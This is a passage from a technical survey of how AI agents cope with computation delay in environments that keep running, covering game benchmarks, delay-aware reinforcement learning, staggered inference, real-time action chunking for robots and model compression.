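The two benchmarks discussed so far average over tasks that depend on time to different degrees. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate them. It rebuilds stages of missions from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* as 103 tasks in a simulated 3D city, where the agent receives a screenshot and answers with keys to hold for up to one second. The simulation normally pauses during each model call. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 62.1% of the tasks with these pauses and 39.8% when the city kept moving.

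| Type of task | Number of tasks | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to a place | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Moving through a building | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing to a height | 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Following a target | 6 | 83.3% | 0% |
| Stopping a moving vehicle | 13 | 15.4% | 0% |
| Escaping the police | 16 | 18.8% | 0% |

While the model computes, a building stays where it is, but a target drives out of range and the police catch a player who stands still. Following targets, stopping vehicles and escaping the police account for 10 of the 23 tasks that the model lost without the pause. Most or all of the other 13 must have been driving and water tasks, because its score on flying was already zero. Three experienced players, also without a pause, followed every target, stopped 82% of the vehicles and escaped in 81% of the police chases, so these tasks are feasible while the game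 keeps running.

In the running city, the model made 32 decisions per task instead of 63, although the average task lasted 448 seconds of game time instead of 57. It made one decision every 14 seconds, and each action lasted less than a second, so the player spent most of the game with no key pressed.

Pausing the game can also mislead a developer tuning the agent. When Chen and colleagues cut the longest permitted action from one second to half a second, the score in the paused game rose from 62.1% to 66.3%, because the agent saw the result of each action sooner. The agent also needed almost twice as many decisions. Those decisions take no game time while the game is paused, but in a running game, at 14 seconds each, they would add many minutes to a task, so the shorter limit would probably lower the score.

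### Longer reasoning against timely action

Longer reasoning makes a model more likely to choose the right action but delays that action. Tang and colleagues tested six models under three clock settings. When the clock was stopped, the delay did not matter, and more reasoning effort raised the success of all six models.

On the token clock, high effort lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30%, as the table above shows, but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. Tang and colleagues describe the effect on the wall clock as mixed, but only one of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, gained from high effort in the first run. Averaged over all three runs, all six did better with low effort, by 3 to 7 percentage points. Three further models, including GPT-6 Astra, did better with high effort, by about one point or less. A difference of 3 points is one or two tasks, so the evidence for any single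 model is weak, but none of the nine gained much from thinking longer.

Wen and colleagues used their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, with the token clock described earlier, to compare two agents on three games scored from 0 to 1. The planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, and may think across several game steps. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, which answers briefly, and must act at every step.

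- **Less time per step.** As the time for each step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. The reactive agent's score hardly changed.
- **Harder games.** With the time per step fixed, harder layouts lowered the reactive agent's score from 0.89 to 0.15.

In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent worked out that this food was a trap, but its reasoning was based on an outdated board. A third agent combines the two approaches by having a fast model read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. Its score fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and to 0.50 in hard games. It also came first in all three games when Wen and colleagues repeated the test in wall-clock time, with six minutes per step.

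When Wen and colleagues stopped the slow model, R1, at a token limit, its interrupted answers usually contained no action. It therefore scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* tests models on a version of Frogger in which a frog has to cross a road full of cars and come back. It counts a loss as a logic error if the frog moved into danger, and as a real-time error if a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in different ways and tested them with 50 to 400 tokens per step of the game.

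| Tokens per step | Trained with the game waiting: won | Trained with a fixed limit on reasoning: won |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% |

The first copy made no logic errors and lost only while it was still thinking, whereas the second always answered in time and lost only by making wrong moves. These problems have opposite remedies, so a developer cannot tell from the win rate alone whether the agent should think more or less.

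The right amount of reasoning also changes within a game. Tang and colleagues give the example of Tetris, where a player can compare placements while a piece is high above the stack but has to decide quickly as it comes down. A fixed limit is therefore too short at some moments and too long at others. Skipping reasoning altogether did not help in Frogger or Snake, where models that learned to reason with the clock running matched or beat a copy that learned to act without reasoning, even at 50 tokens per step.

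### Why a fast model still fails

Speed alone does not determine how well models play games that keep running. In Pan's benchmark, all ten decision models answered in less than a second on average, and without further adaptation their scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62 out of 100. StartLux 27B scored highest, though it was one of the slowest at 0.82 seconds. The fastest, JevK5 4B, answered in 0.25 seconds and scored 7.42. The scores leave a lot of room for improvement, but they do not show how far the models are from a person, because Pan and colleagues chose the targets themselves and report no human scores.

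Two pairs of related models in Snake, where a step lasts 0.667 seconds, show how speed and quality interact:

| Model | Median response in Snake | Score in Snake |
|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash 9B | 0.30 s | 0.2 |
| Clef 27B | 0.58 s | 22.7 |
| StartLux 4B | 0.24 s | 21.5 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.86 s | 2.4 |

Both Clef models answer within one step, and the larger one plays far better. StartLux 27B usually answers too late for the next step, and the 4B version easily beats it. But in Tetris, where a decision is due only once per piece, StartLux 27B scored 33.1 and the 4B version 7.9. It seems that an agent must keep pace with the game, but beyond that point better choices matter more than extra speed. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were only ten tasks per game and the models differ in more than size and speed.

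Tang's results are consistent with this. Jev, which attempted only the web tasks, averaged 0.47 seconds per decision and solved an average of 20% of them. GPT-6 Astra took four seconds per decision and solved 52%. Three models without adjustable reasoning, including Jev, hardly ever failed by thinking for too long. They failed more often than the others by acting when they should have waited or waiting when they should have acted, and these errors made up 26% of their failures.

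In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra, running at low effort, saw a gap in the road ahead and clear road to its right. It decided to wait one second and crashed 1.3 seconds after the observation. In a cruise-booking task, GPT-5.6 Sol had correctly closed two cancelled departures when an update reopened one of them. The model received the new screen six seconds later, in time to close the departure again, but it waited and then moved on without doing so.

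Better decisions can raise the score without any gain in speed. Jev's average score rose from 13.5 to 24.2 when Pan and colleagues gave it written advice that GPT-6.1 Sol had prepared between games.

### When the paused score is the better guide

Pausing does not make a test less accurate when the task doesn't need quick responses. Results on *GTAGym*'s walking and indoor tasks were the same with and without pausing, and Zhang and colleagues say three of their public test games, *Civilization*, *Pokémon Crystal* and *The Incredible Machine*, need no real-time responses. A developer whose agent will do only such tasks can use the paused test, which is easier to repeat.

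The paused score is also more useful for comparing models that are all too slow for the running game. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.5 in Pan's running games, while GLiClass, a 0.4-billion-parameter text classifier, scored 4.4. This difference does not show that the classifier understands Mario better. A score near zero can show only that a model is too slow, not which of two slow models would play better on faster hardware or be the better teacher for a fast one.

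Jev is the better choice for playing the running game as it is today, scoring 13.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.5, although GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher when the game was paused.

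## Training a policy to expect delay

A developer who cannot remove a delay can train the agent with the delay in place, so that it learns which actions still work when they take effect late. Missing information still limits how well the agent can do, as in the example of the flipping bit. But many agents fall well short of that limit, and training with the delay can close part of the gap.

### Learning from the action already under way

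Giving the policy its pending actions as input makes the delayed problem solvable in principle, but ordinary algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) are still slow to solve it because they have to learn from data that a new action has no effect until the next step. The real-time actor-critic (RTAC) of Ramstedt and Pal builds this fact, which the developer already knows, into the learning rule.

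Let a be the action under way in state s, r the reward, s′ the next state, and b the action that the policy chooses in the meantime. RTAC's critic estimates v(s, a), the return to expect when a is under way in s. Leaving out a bonus for varied behaviour, it learns towards the target

r + γ · v(s′, b), with b drawn from π(b | s, a)

The stored record of s, a, r and s′ stays valid for any next command b that the policy chooses while a takes effect. Suppose a car brakes from 10 to 8 metres per second while its policy chooses "steer left" as the next command. The car would still have slowed to 8 if the policy had chosen "steer right", so the algorithm can try out any next command on the same record. The policy learns to prefer the b with the highest v(s′, b).

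Ramstedt and Pal compared RTAC with SAC on six simulated bodies, with eight training runs each, and on two driving tasks with camera images. Under a one-step delay, RTAC learned faster and earned higher returns than SAC. With that delay, it also beat SAC running without one in both driving tasks and on four of the six bodies. Ramstedt and Pal suggest that this last result comes from using one network for both policy and critic. Better handling of delay cannot explain it, since a delay never helps the best policy. Tests of a version with separate networks indicated that the new learning target accounts for a large part of RTAC's lead over SAC under delay.

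RTAC covers a delay of exactly one step. A faster policy has to wait for the next observation before its action takes effect, and a developer has to split a slower one into stages that each fit within a step.

The same reasoning extends to longer delays. If an action needs three steps to take effect, the next three recorded states stay valid whatever the policy chose in between. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, use this to estimate values over several steps at once, even when the delay varies. Their algorithm, Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic, clearly outperformed SAC on versions of the MuJoCo tasks with added delays. The policy still has to learn what a long list of pending actions will do, which the networks of Derman and colleagues failed to do at 25 steps.

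### Predicting the state at the time of effect

In delay-aware model-based learning, an agent instead learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict the state in which its action will take effect. Derman and colleagues adopted this approach after their networks that took pending actions as input failed. Their method runs the model forward through the pending actions, then picks the action that would be best in the predicted state if there were no delay. The policy therefore doesn't need the pending actions as input.

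When the delay is random, the agent does not know how far ahead to predict. The agent of Wikman and colleagues prepares for every delay up to a maximum of L steps. For each possible delay k, it does the following:

1. It estimates which k actions the machine will carry out before the new ones arrive.
2. It converts the observed state into a learned internal description and runs the model through those k actions.
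3. The policy chooses an action for the predicted state, the model advances by that action, and the policy chooses again, until there are h actions.

The agent sends all L sequences together, and the buffer beside the machine plays the one that matches the actual delay. With L = 8 and h = 5, for example, each decision contains 40 actions. The simulated humanoid mentioned earlier used this method.

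The model's prediction errors grow with the delay. If a model estimates the speed of a conveyor belt at 9 centimetres per second and the true speed is 10, its prediction of the belt's position is off by 2 millimetres after 0.2 seconds and by 2 centimetres after 2 seconds. Running the model also takes time, which adds to the delay.

Events that the model cannot predict are a separate problem. If a pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right, a model that predicts only the average position puts them in the middle, where they will not be. A model that represents both possibilities avoids this mistake, but it still cannot predict which one will happen.

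### Varying the delay in simulation

Developers can also change the simulator instead of the algorithm. They usually measure the real system's delay, reproduce it in simulation, and vary it during training so that the policy does not depend on one exact value.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of algorithms and tests for reinforcement learning under changed conditions, trace this practice to two projects from 2018. Tan and colleagues modelled latency in the simulator in which they trained a four-legged robot, and Peng and colleagues varied the physics and the time between commands. RobustRLlib has three such changes:

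| Change | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Observation delay | It gives the policy the state from δ milliseconds earlier, interpolating between stored observations. |
| Action delay | It carries out the command from a whole number of steps earlier. |
| Control-period variation | It holds each command for a random extra time. |

Interpolation keeps short delays from disappearing through rounding. If observations are 20 milliseconds apart and the delay is 30, the policy receives a state halfway between the observations that are 20 and 40 milliseconds old.

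For the control period, the simulator uses

Δt = Δt₀ + ξ

where Δt₀ is the normal period and ξ follows an exponential distribution, so most extra times are short and a few are long. The simulator draws ξ anew for every decision and its rate λ once per run. In a set of conditions based on Peng and colleagues' work, λ lies between 50 and 400 per second, which gives an average extra time of 2.5 to 20 milliseconds.

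RobustRLlib mostly applies these changes when testing finished policies, so its results largely show what happens without delay training. In one test, a simulated one-legged hopper received each command only one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late. Two of the library's strongest algorithms lost about two-thirds of their score, because a late correction makes the hopper fall.

Varying physical properties in training can also help a policy handle delay. Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with the simulator, the one that performed best under execution delay had trained with varied gravity, body shape and motor strength, but never with a delay. The action delays in that test were at most one step, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

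Varying the delay can also make a policy worse if it cannot tell which delay applies. For the bit that flips with probability 0.9, the best guess from a one-step-old observation is the opposite value, which is right 90% of the time. If the observation is two steps old, the best guess is the same value, which is right 82% of the time. When both delays are equally common, an agent that knows the delay is right 86% of the time, while one that does not is right at most 54% of the time. A policy with a memory may be able to work out the delay by comparing its recent commands with the movements that followed.

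### Learning from a street that does not pause

The methods so far add a delay to a training environment that otherwise pauses while the policy decides. Xu and colleagues trained a policy in their simulated city, where the street kept moving during every decision. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from recorded attempts instead of acting during training.

A route-planning program that could read the exact speed of each pedestrian produced the recordings by driving 105 training attempts with a fixed delay of three seconds per decision. A small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, then learned to estimate the return of each of the 16 possible actions from camera images and text alone. The reward was 1 point per metre of progress, minus 10 points for each collision while moving, 5 for each collision while computing, and 0.1 for each second. Collisions during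 a wait therefore counted against the earlier actions that had led to them.

The trained policy then drove 120 attempts of its own, and Xu and colleagues trained a new copy on both sets of recordings. They tested it twice on each of 16 tasks in two unfamiliar maps, always with the three-second delay. For comparison, they prompted the model without training it and trained a copy by behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions.

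| Method | Reached the destination | Collisions per 100 m | Progress per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.62 m |
| Behaviour cloning | 87.5% | 6.7 | 2.08 m |
| Reinforcement learning, planner's recordings | 78.1% | 3.7 | 3.25 m |
| Reinforcement learning, both sets | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.94 m |

The final policy collided 8.9 times less often than the prompted model and 3.4 times less often than the behaviour-cloning policy. The second comparison is not quite even, because the final policy had about twice as much training data as the behaviour-cloning policy. With the same data, reinforcement learning reduced collisions by a factor of 1.8, but the policy reached the destination in 25 of 32 attempts instead of 28.

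Longer moves explain part of the gain, because the policy stopped to compute less often. At three seconds per decision, the final policy stood in the street computing for about 102 seconds per 100 metres, 29% less than the 144 seconds for behaviour cloning. Collisions during computation fell more sharply, by 66%, from 3.41 to 1.16 per attempt, so the policy probably also learned to stop in safer places. It still averaged 1.59 collisions per attempt overall.

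### A slow teacher and a fast student

Pan and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained only its instructions. Their method, TORSI, is behind the written advice that raised the decision model Jev's average score in running games from 13.51 to 24.19. GPT-6.1 Sol, which is too slow to play these games itself, acts as the teacher. Each round has four steps:

1. Jev, the student, plays ten practice tasks per type of game with the clock running, and the program records every observation, answer and delay.
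2. The teacher studies the failures, returns to saved moments and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed.
3. The teacher drafts instructions, Jev tries them at its normal speed in the running game, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays ten separate validation tasks with the final draft, which replaces the old instructions only if the average score rises.

One lesson for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev doesn't call the teacher during the final test, so the advice adds no call to a slow model.

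Both kinds of practice mattered. The table gives Jev's test score after one round, compared with 13.51 at the start.

| What the teacher used besides the recorded failures | Jev's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.08 |
| Its own practice in paused games | 14.14 |
| Jev's trials in running games | 13.07 |
| Both | 19.35 |

A plan that works in a paused game may fail at Jev's speed, and the trials detect such failures. Pan and colleagues gave the versions different amounts of practice, so the table does not fully separate the effect of the kind of practice from the effect of the amount.

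With ten tasks per game, chance may also affect the scores. In Temple, the obstacle-dodging game, the first round's instructions scored 47.04 on the validation tasks but 24.90 on the test tasks. The same instructions raised the average score of another fast model, StartLux 4B, from 12.22 to 25.05, but about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple. StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse in Tetris and Temple.

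TORSI needs an environment that can return to a saved moment. A game allows this, but a street or a market does not.

### Training a market maker on recorded data

A recorded market cannot react to a new trader, so it is a poor training environment even with an accurate delay. Ragel and Challet (2024), in *Consistent Time Travel for Realistic Interactions with Historical Data*, mainly address this problem, but their method also includes a delay. They trained a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the spread between the two prices.

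At each decision, the agent places each of its two orders at the best or second-best price, or sells off everything it has accumulated. It must wait a minimum time before updating its orders. With about 200,000 market events and 20,000 decisions a day, roughly ten events occur between decisions. During that time, the old orders stay in the market and can fill at outdated prices. The training reward adds up the gains and losses from all those events.

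After the agent acts, ordinary replay continues with the next recorded event, as if the agent had done nothing. Ragel and Challet instead jump to another moment of the same day when the spread was about the same, the balance of buy and sell orders leaned the same way, and other traders soon made the same kinds of changes to the order book as the agent did. The data that follows includes the market's reaction to those changes.

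The experiment used four days of trading in shares of the French company Total, with 48 agents trained per day for each kind of replay. The table gives the average gain per decision on days the agents had not trained on.

| | Tested on ordinary replay | Tested on replay with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary replay | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Trained on replay with jumps | 6.1 | 13.2 |

In each test, the agents that had trained on the same kind of replay gained the most. The figures 13.2 and 7.6 come from different tests, so comparing them would be misleading. On replay with jumps, the matching training added 1.5 points. No test on a live market shows which kind of replay is closer to reality. Both kinds had the same delay, so the experiment also cannot show how much training with a delay helps. Ragel and Challet describe a more realistic version with separate delays for receiving data, computing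 and sending orders, but they did not use it.

### When the live delay is outside the trained range

A policy trained to compensate for one delay can do worse at another delay than a policy that ignores delay altogether, if the best action changes with the delay. An agent trained on the bit with flip probability 0.9 and a one-step delay learns to guess the opposite of what it observes. If the live delay is two steps, it is right only 18% of the time, while an agent that simply repeats its observation is right 82% of the time. At a flip probability of 0.1, repeating the observation is the best guess at every delay, so what the agent learns at one delay is still the best policy at any other.

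RobustRLlib includes two tests with delays beyond the training range. In simulation, three of five algorithms trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk with action delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds and other variations. Chen, Hu and colleagues then tested all five at delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest walking scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of these runs. This figure combines delays inside and outside the training range, so it does not show how many falls happened at 80 milliseconds.

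A robot arm that opened a drawer was much less sensitive to delay. Its policies trained with delays of up to about 33 milliseconds and were tested under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, including delays of 50 and 67 milliseconds. The two best policies opened the drawer in 99.6% of attempts on average. Even if every failure happened under the two longer delays, the success rate under those delays would still be about 97%. But one of these policies strained the arm's joints beyond the permitted limit in every attempt, so its success rate alone does not show that it coped well.

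Xu and colleagues used only a three-second delay in their policy's recordings, training and test. Nobody has measured how the policy would behave with a delay of one second or ten.

A delay shorter than the one a policy trained with is easier to fix than a longer one. If the policy trained with a three-second delay and the computer answers in one second, the software can hold the action for another two seconds, which restores the trained timing but slows the reaction. Software cannot make a late answer arrive earlier, so developers have reason to include the real system's longest delays in training and to choose a safe default action for any that are longer.

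## Acting while the model is still computing

Training a policy to expect a delay does not shorten the delay. Developers can also rearrange the computing so that actions keep arriving while the model works on later ones. This can fill steps that the agent would otherwise skip, or it can base actions on more recent observations, but a method that does one may not do the other. These methods usually require extra computing or make the agent's decisions less careful.

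### Several copies of one model

The most direct way to fill every step is to run several copies of the same model and start them at different times, which Riemer and colleagues call staggered inference. If a decision takes C seconds and a step lasts Δ seconds, the agent needs

N = ⌈C / Δ⌉

copies. Suppose a decision takes three steps. The first copy observes at steps 0, 3 and 6, the second at steps 1, 4 and 7, and the third at steps 2, 5 and 8. From step 3 on, the agent has a new action at every step. If all three copies started together, their answers would also arrive together, and only one of them could take effect.

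Copies drift out of rhythm when some computations take longer than others. One of the two algorithms by Riemer and colleagues keeps the spacing even:

1. The program records the longest computing time so far.
2. A copy that finishes sooner holds its action until that much time has passed since it started computing.
3. If a copy takes longer than the record, the program updates the record and makes the other copies wait, each according to its place in the cycle. With four copies and a record that rises by 8 milliseconds, the other three wait 2, 4 and 6 milliseconds.

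The actions then arrive at regular intervals, but each is delayed as long as the slowest one. The other algorithm spaces the copies based on their average computing time. It needs fewer copies when computing times vary a lot, but the actions arrive at irregular intervals, which makes learning harder.

Riemer and colleagues tested the first algorithm on a simulated Game Boy running at normal speed. *Pokémon Blue* mostly waits for the player, so a slow agent loses only time. With a model of 100 million parameters, an agent with staggered copies won more battles and caught more Pokémon in the same time than agents that computed one decision at a time. Part of this gain came from also running the learning updates in separate processes. *Tetris* keeps running while the agent computes, and agents that computed one decision at a time did no better than random play once their models had a million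 parameters or more. Staggered agents scored much higher, even with around a billion parameters.

The number of copies grew in proportion to the computing time, and each copy had its own processor core. A model that takes 70 frames to make a decision therefore needs 70 copies and 70 times the computing. Riemer and colleagues did not test copies that share one graphics processor, which would also compete for its memory.

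Staggering removes skipped steps but does not reduce the action age. For the bit that flips with probability 0.1, three copies raise the best possible match rate from 0.708 to 0.756, because the agent no longer has to hold each guess for three steps. The rate cannot go higher, even with a fourth copy, because every guess still relies on an observation that is three steps old. The same limit appeared in three Atari games. In *Krull*, where events are predictable, staggered agents beat the human score despite a long delay, but in *Boxing*, where the opponent moves unpredictably, they struggled to stay at the human level.

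### Shortcuts through the network

A neural network processes its input in layers, one after another, and usually most of the layers sit idle while one works. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) run the layers like an assembly line. Each layer passes on its result and immediately starts on the next observation. If a network has N layers and each takes δ steps, a new action comes out every δ steps instead of every N · δ. Each action is still based on an observation from N · δ steps earlier, because the observation has to pass through every layer.

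To make the actions younger, Anokin and colleagues add shortcuts, which they call temporal skip connections. These carry new observations past some of the layers. With three layers that take one step each, every action then combines three sources:

- an observation that is one step old and has passed through one layer
- an observation that is two steps old and has passed through two layers
- an observation that is three steps old and has passed through all three layers

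For the flipping bit, the shortcuts raise the best match rate from 0.756 to 0.900, because a single layer is enough to read the bit. They also reduce the loss per step in the earlier worst-case formula for delay regret, from 1 − q^⌈Nδ⌉ to 1 − q^⌈δ⌉.

Shortcuts therefore reduce both skipped steps and action age without copying the model. However, they can lower the quality of actions, since one layer may not be able to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. They suit tasks in which the newest information is simple and the complicated information changes slowly. In a maze, for example, the full network can process the walls while the shortcut supplies the agent's current position.

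Anokin and colleagues tested the shortcuts on four simulated bodies and a set of small games, giving the agent its recent actions as an additional input. In many of these environments, the agents did about as well as one that computed instantly, as long as each layer took little time. Running a network's N layers in parallel would ideally let it produce outputs N times as often, but the measured speed-up on ordinary processors was between 6% and 350%.

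### Joining one action chunk to the next

A single copy of a model that outputs action chunks can supply an action for every step if it starts computing the next chunk before the current one runs out. A robot that waits between chunks stands still while the model computes. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that this pause would be invisible only if the model finished computing within one control step, which is practically unattainable. The widely used robot model π0 takes 46 milliseconds to process its inputs before it generates any action, while a control step often lasts 20 milliseconds.

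Starting early means the old and new chunks may follow different plans. For example, the old chunk might move the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching halfway would then cause a violent jerk, and averaging the two would send the arm towards the obstacle. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses this with real-time chunking, which makes the new chunk continue the old one. The method works with models that turn random numbers into a chunk over several rounds of correction.

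Take a chunk of 16 actions, a robot that carries out five of them before the next computation starts, and a delay of four steps. When the computation starts, 11 actions of the old chunk remain, and the robot will carry out four of these before the new chunk is ready. In every round of correction, the program pulls the new chunk towards the old one with these weights:

| Actions in the new chunk | What the old chunk contains for these steps | Weight of the old chunk |
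|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | actions that the robot carries out during the computation | 1 |
| 5 to 11 | planned actions that can still change | 0.71, falling to 0.01 |
| 12 to 16 | nothing | 0 |

The weights in the middle row follow the formula

W = c · (e^c − 1) / (e − 1), with c = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)

where H is the length of the chunk, s the number of actions carried out before the next computation starts, d the delay in steps, and i the position in the chunk, counting from zero. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips its first four actions and continues with the fifth. The gradual decline in the weights makes the robot keep to its current plan at first while still responding to the new image. When Black and colleagues fixed only the first d actions, the new chunk was more likely to switch plans, especially when d was small.

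Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot with π0.5, which outputs actions in one-second chunks of 50. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. They also added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. Each method had ten attempts per task at each delay, for a total of 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time.

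Real-time chunking completed the most work per minute at every delay and did not slow down as the delay grew. A robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much at the longer delays that the safety stop halted them. Real-time chunking was faster than pausing even after Black and colleagues subtracted the time spent pausing, so the robot probably also made fewer mistakes with real-time chunking.

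Real-time chunking increases the model's latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds, because pulling the new chunk towards the old one takes extra computation in every round. It removes the pauses but does not by itself shorten the time between an observation and the actions based on it. If the delay is six steps of 20 milliseconds and the robot carries out 25 actions from each chunk, those actions come 120 to 600 milliseconds after the observation, whether or not the robot pauses. But without pauses, the robot can replace its chunks more often. If it carried out only six actions from each chunk, the last would come 220 milliseconds after the observation. In simulated throwing and balancing tasks, real-time chunking did better the fewer actions it carried out from each chunk.

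*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moves the extra work into training. The model receives the first few actions of a chunk as given and learns to produce the rest. The number of given actions varies at random between 0 and 10, which covers delays of up to 200 milliseconds. When the robot is running, the program supplies the actions already under way. On a real robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the total latency was 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method, and the two had similar success rates and speeds. In simulation, the new version did better at delays of two or more steps and very slightly worse at shorter ones. Its drawback is that the developer has to guess the range of delays before training.

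Two other successors also avoid the correction rounds. *VLASH* (2025) calculates where the robot will be when the new chunk takes effect and gives the model that position instead of the current one. This corrects for the robot's own movement, which can be predicted from the commands under way, but if someone pushes a cup in the meantime, the image still shows it in its old place. *FlashVLA* (2026) links each chunk to the previous one inside the network and speeds up the model's output. In one set of simulated tasks, it cut the time per step from 53.8 to 22.1 milliseconds compared with a version of π0.5 that waits between chunks, while success rose from 96.9% to 97.8%. In a second simulated set, success was 90.6%, compared with 86.9% for *VLASH* at the same delay, but the time per step fell only from 47.4 to 43.8 milliseconds.

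### A fast controller under a slow planner

Joining action chunks works for delays of a few hundred milliseconds. When the large model takes seconds, even a perfectly joined chunk is too old to use in a corridor full of moving people, so developers add a small model that uses the newest observation to adjust the large model's plan.

In *AsyncVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a wheeled robot that moves indoors and outdoors. A model with more than 8 billion parameters runs on a workstation and sends its plan to the robot over Wi-Fi. A smaller model with 76 million parameters runs on the robot eight times a second. It uses the large model's latest plan, the current camera image, and a comparison of that image with the older one on which the plan was based. The delay between sending an image and receiving a plan varied from 0.28 to 6 seconds, and at top speed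 the robot can travel 1.8 metres in 6 seconds.

The team trained the small model on plans of varying age and gave extra weight to recordings in which the robot suddenly changed course, for instance to avoid a pedestrian. Then they trained both models together. They tested five systems in ten cluttered places, twice in each:

| System | Reached the goal without a collision | Collisions with people per attempt |
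|---|---|---|
| Large model on the workstation, small model on the robot | 85% | 0.10 |
| The same two models, both on the workstation | 30% | 0.50 |
| The same arrangement as in the first row, without joint training | 25% | 1.05 |
| The original large model alone, on the workstation | 45% | 1.05 |
| A different small model alone, on the robot | 25% | 1.00 |

The first two rows use the same models, so the large difference in success comes from where the small model runs. With only 20 attempts per system, the exact percentages are uncertain, but 17 successes against 6 is unlikely to be chance. The third row shows that adding a fast controller to an existing model is not enough. The two must be trained together, which rules out models whose developers do not release the weights. When the instruction also described the route, such as following a wall, the combined system complied in 75% of cases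 and the original large model in 83%. The test had only twelve places, so the difference may be a single attempt.

*TIC-VLA* also tells the fast controller how old the slow model's reasoning is. The best response to an old plan depends on its age, as it did for the flipping bit. The paper reports that the system did better than earlier models in simulation and on a real robot, even when the reasoning took several seconds.

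The fast layer does not have to be a neural network. Zheng and colleagues used fixed rules to choose which object to rescue next from a simulated fire, flood or storm, while a language model checked the choice in the background and corrected it if necessary. The agent acted immediately, without waiting for the check. They then replaced the rules with a language model that plans several rescues in one call. The agent follows this plan until the situation has changed too much, which the program measures with a staleness score:

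staleness = λ_T · S_T + λ_A · S_A + λ_O · S_O + λ_H · S_H

The four S terms measure how much time has passed, how far the agent has moved, how much the objects have changed and how far the hazard has spread. The λ terms are their weights. When the score reaches 0.6, the agent discards the plan and asks for a new one.

The share of the objects' value that each agent saved, with the world running during computation, was as follows:

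| Agent | Value saved | Average wait per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.19 | 0.00 s |
| GPT-3.5, deciding each step | 0.25 | 2.54 s |
| Rules with background checks | 0.37 | 0.00 s |
| Planning several rescues per call | 0.40 | 0.40 s |
| Planning several rescues, with background checks | 0.44 | 0.38 s |

Some of this gain comes from training. Zheng and colleagues trained the language models in the last three rows on 1,000 examples produced by GPT-5, and the same training alone raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.25 to 0.35. The waiting times leave out the background computation, so the table does not show how much computation the method uses.

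In all these systems, the fast layer reduces skipped steps. It also lets actions reflect more recent observations, but only for changes it can recognise, as in the layered robots described earlier.

### A smaller or coarser model

The simplest way to reduce both skipped steps and action age is to spend less time on each decision. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, looked for the best compromise between speed and quality in two tasks. They varied the size of the language model Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and computed some layers with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which is faster but less precise.

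To choose the layers, they ran each one on the same text with 16-bit and 4-bit numbers and calculated the relative error:

ε = ‖A₁₆ − A₄‖ / ‖A₁₆‖

A₁₆ and A₄ are the layer's outputs at 16-bit and 4-bit precision. The layers with the smallest errors switch to 4 bits first. The table shows the results as the share of 4-bit layers grew, for the model size that did best in each task. In the fighting game *Street Fighter*, the opponent was the same model at 16-bit precision.

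| Share of layers with 4-bit numbers | Trading, 14 billion parameters | *Street Fighter*, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms, 23.1% return | 222 ms, 72.5% of matches won |
| 20% | 713 ms, 26.5% | 207 ms, 77.5% |
| 30% | not reported | 200 ms, 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms, 12.9% | 192 ms, 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms, 0% | 178 ms, 12.5% |

A little compression helped in both tasks, but more of it soon ruined the model. The gain from the best setting is small in *Street Fighter*, where winning 80% of 40 matches instead of 72.5% means three more wins. The loss at higher compression is much clearer.

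The best model size differed between the tasks. In trading, the 14-billion-parameter model made money even at its slowest, 1,302 milliseconds per decision, while the 7-billion model lost money at every speed, including 386 milliseconds. In *Street Fighter*, the 3-billion model beat the larger ones because it was faster. The 1.5-billion model was faster still, at 142 milliseconds, but played worse. Its extra speed didn't help because the game carries out only about five actions per second, so an answer that takes less than 200 milliseconds has to wait.

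The trading returns do not predict real earnings. They come from a single day's prices of two stocks, and the simulated exchange gives faster agents better prices under a rule that Kang and colleagues wrote. The results do show that the right model depends on the task, so a developer has to test several sizes in an environment that keeps changing while the model computes.

### Where the computing happens

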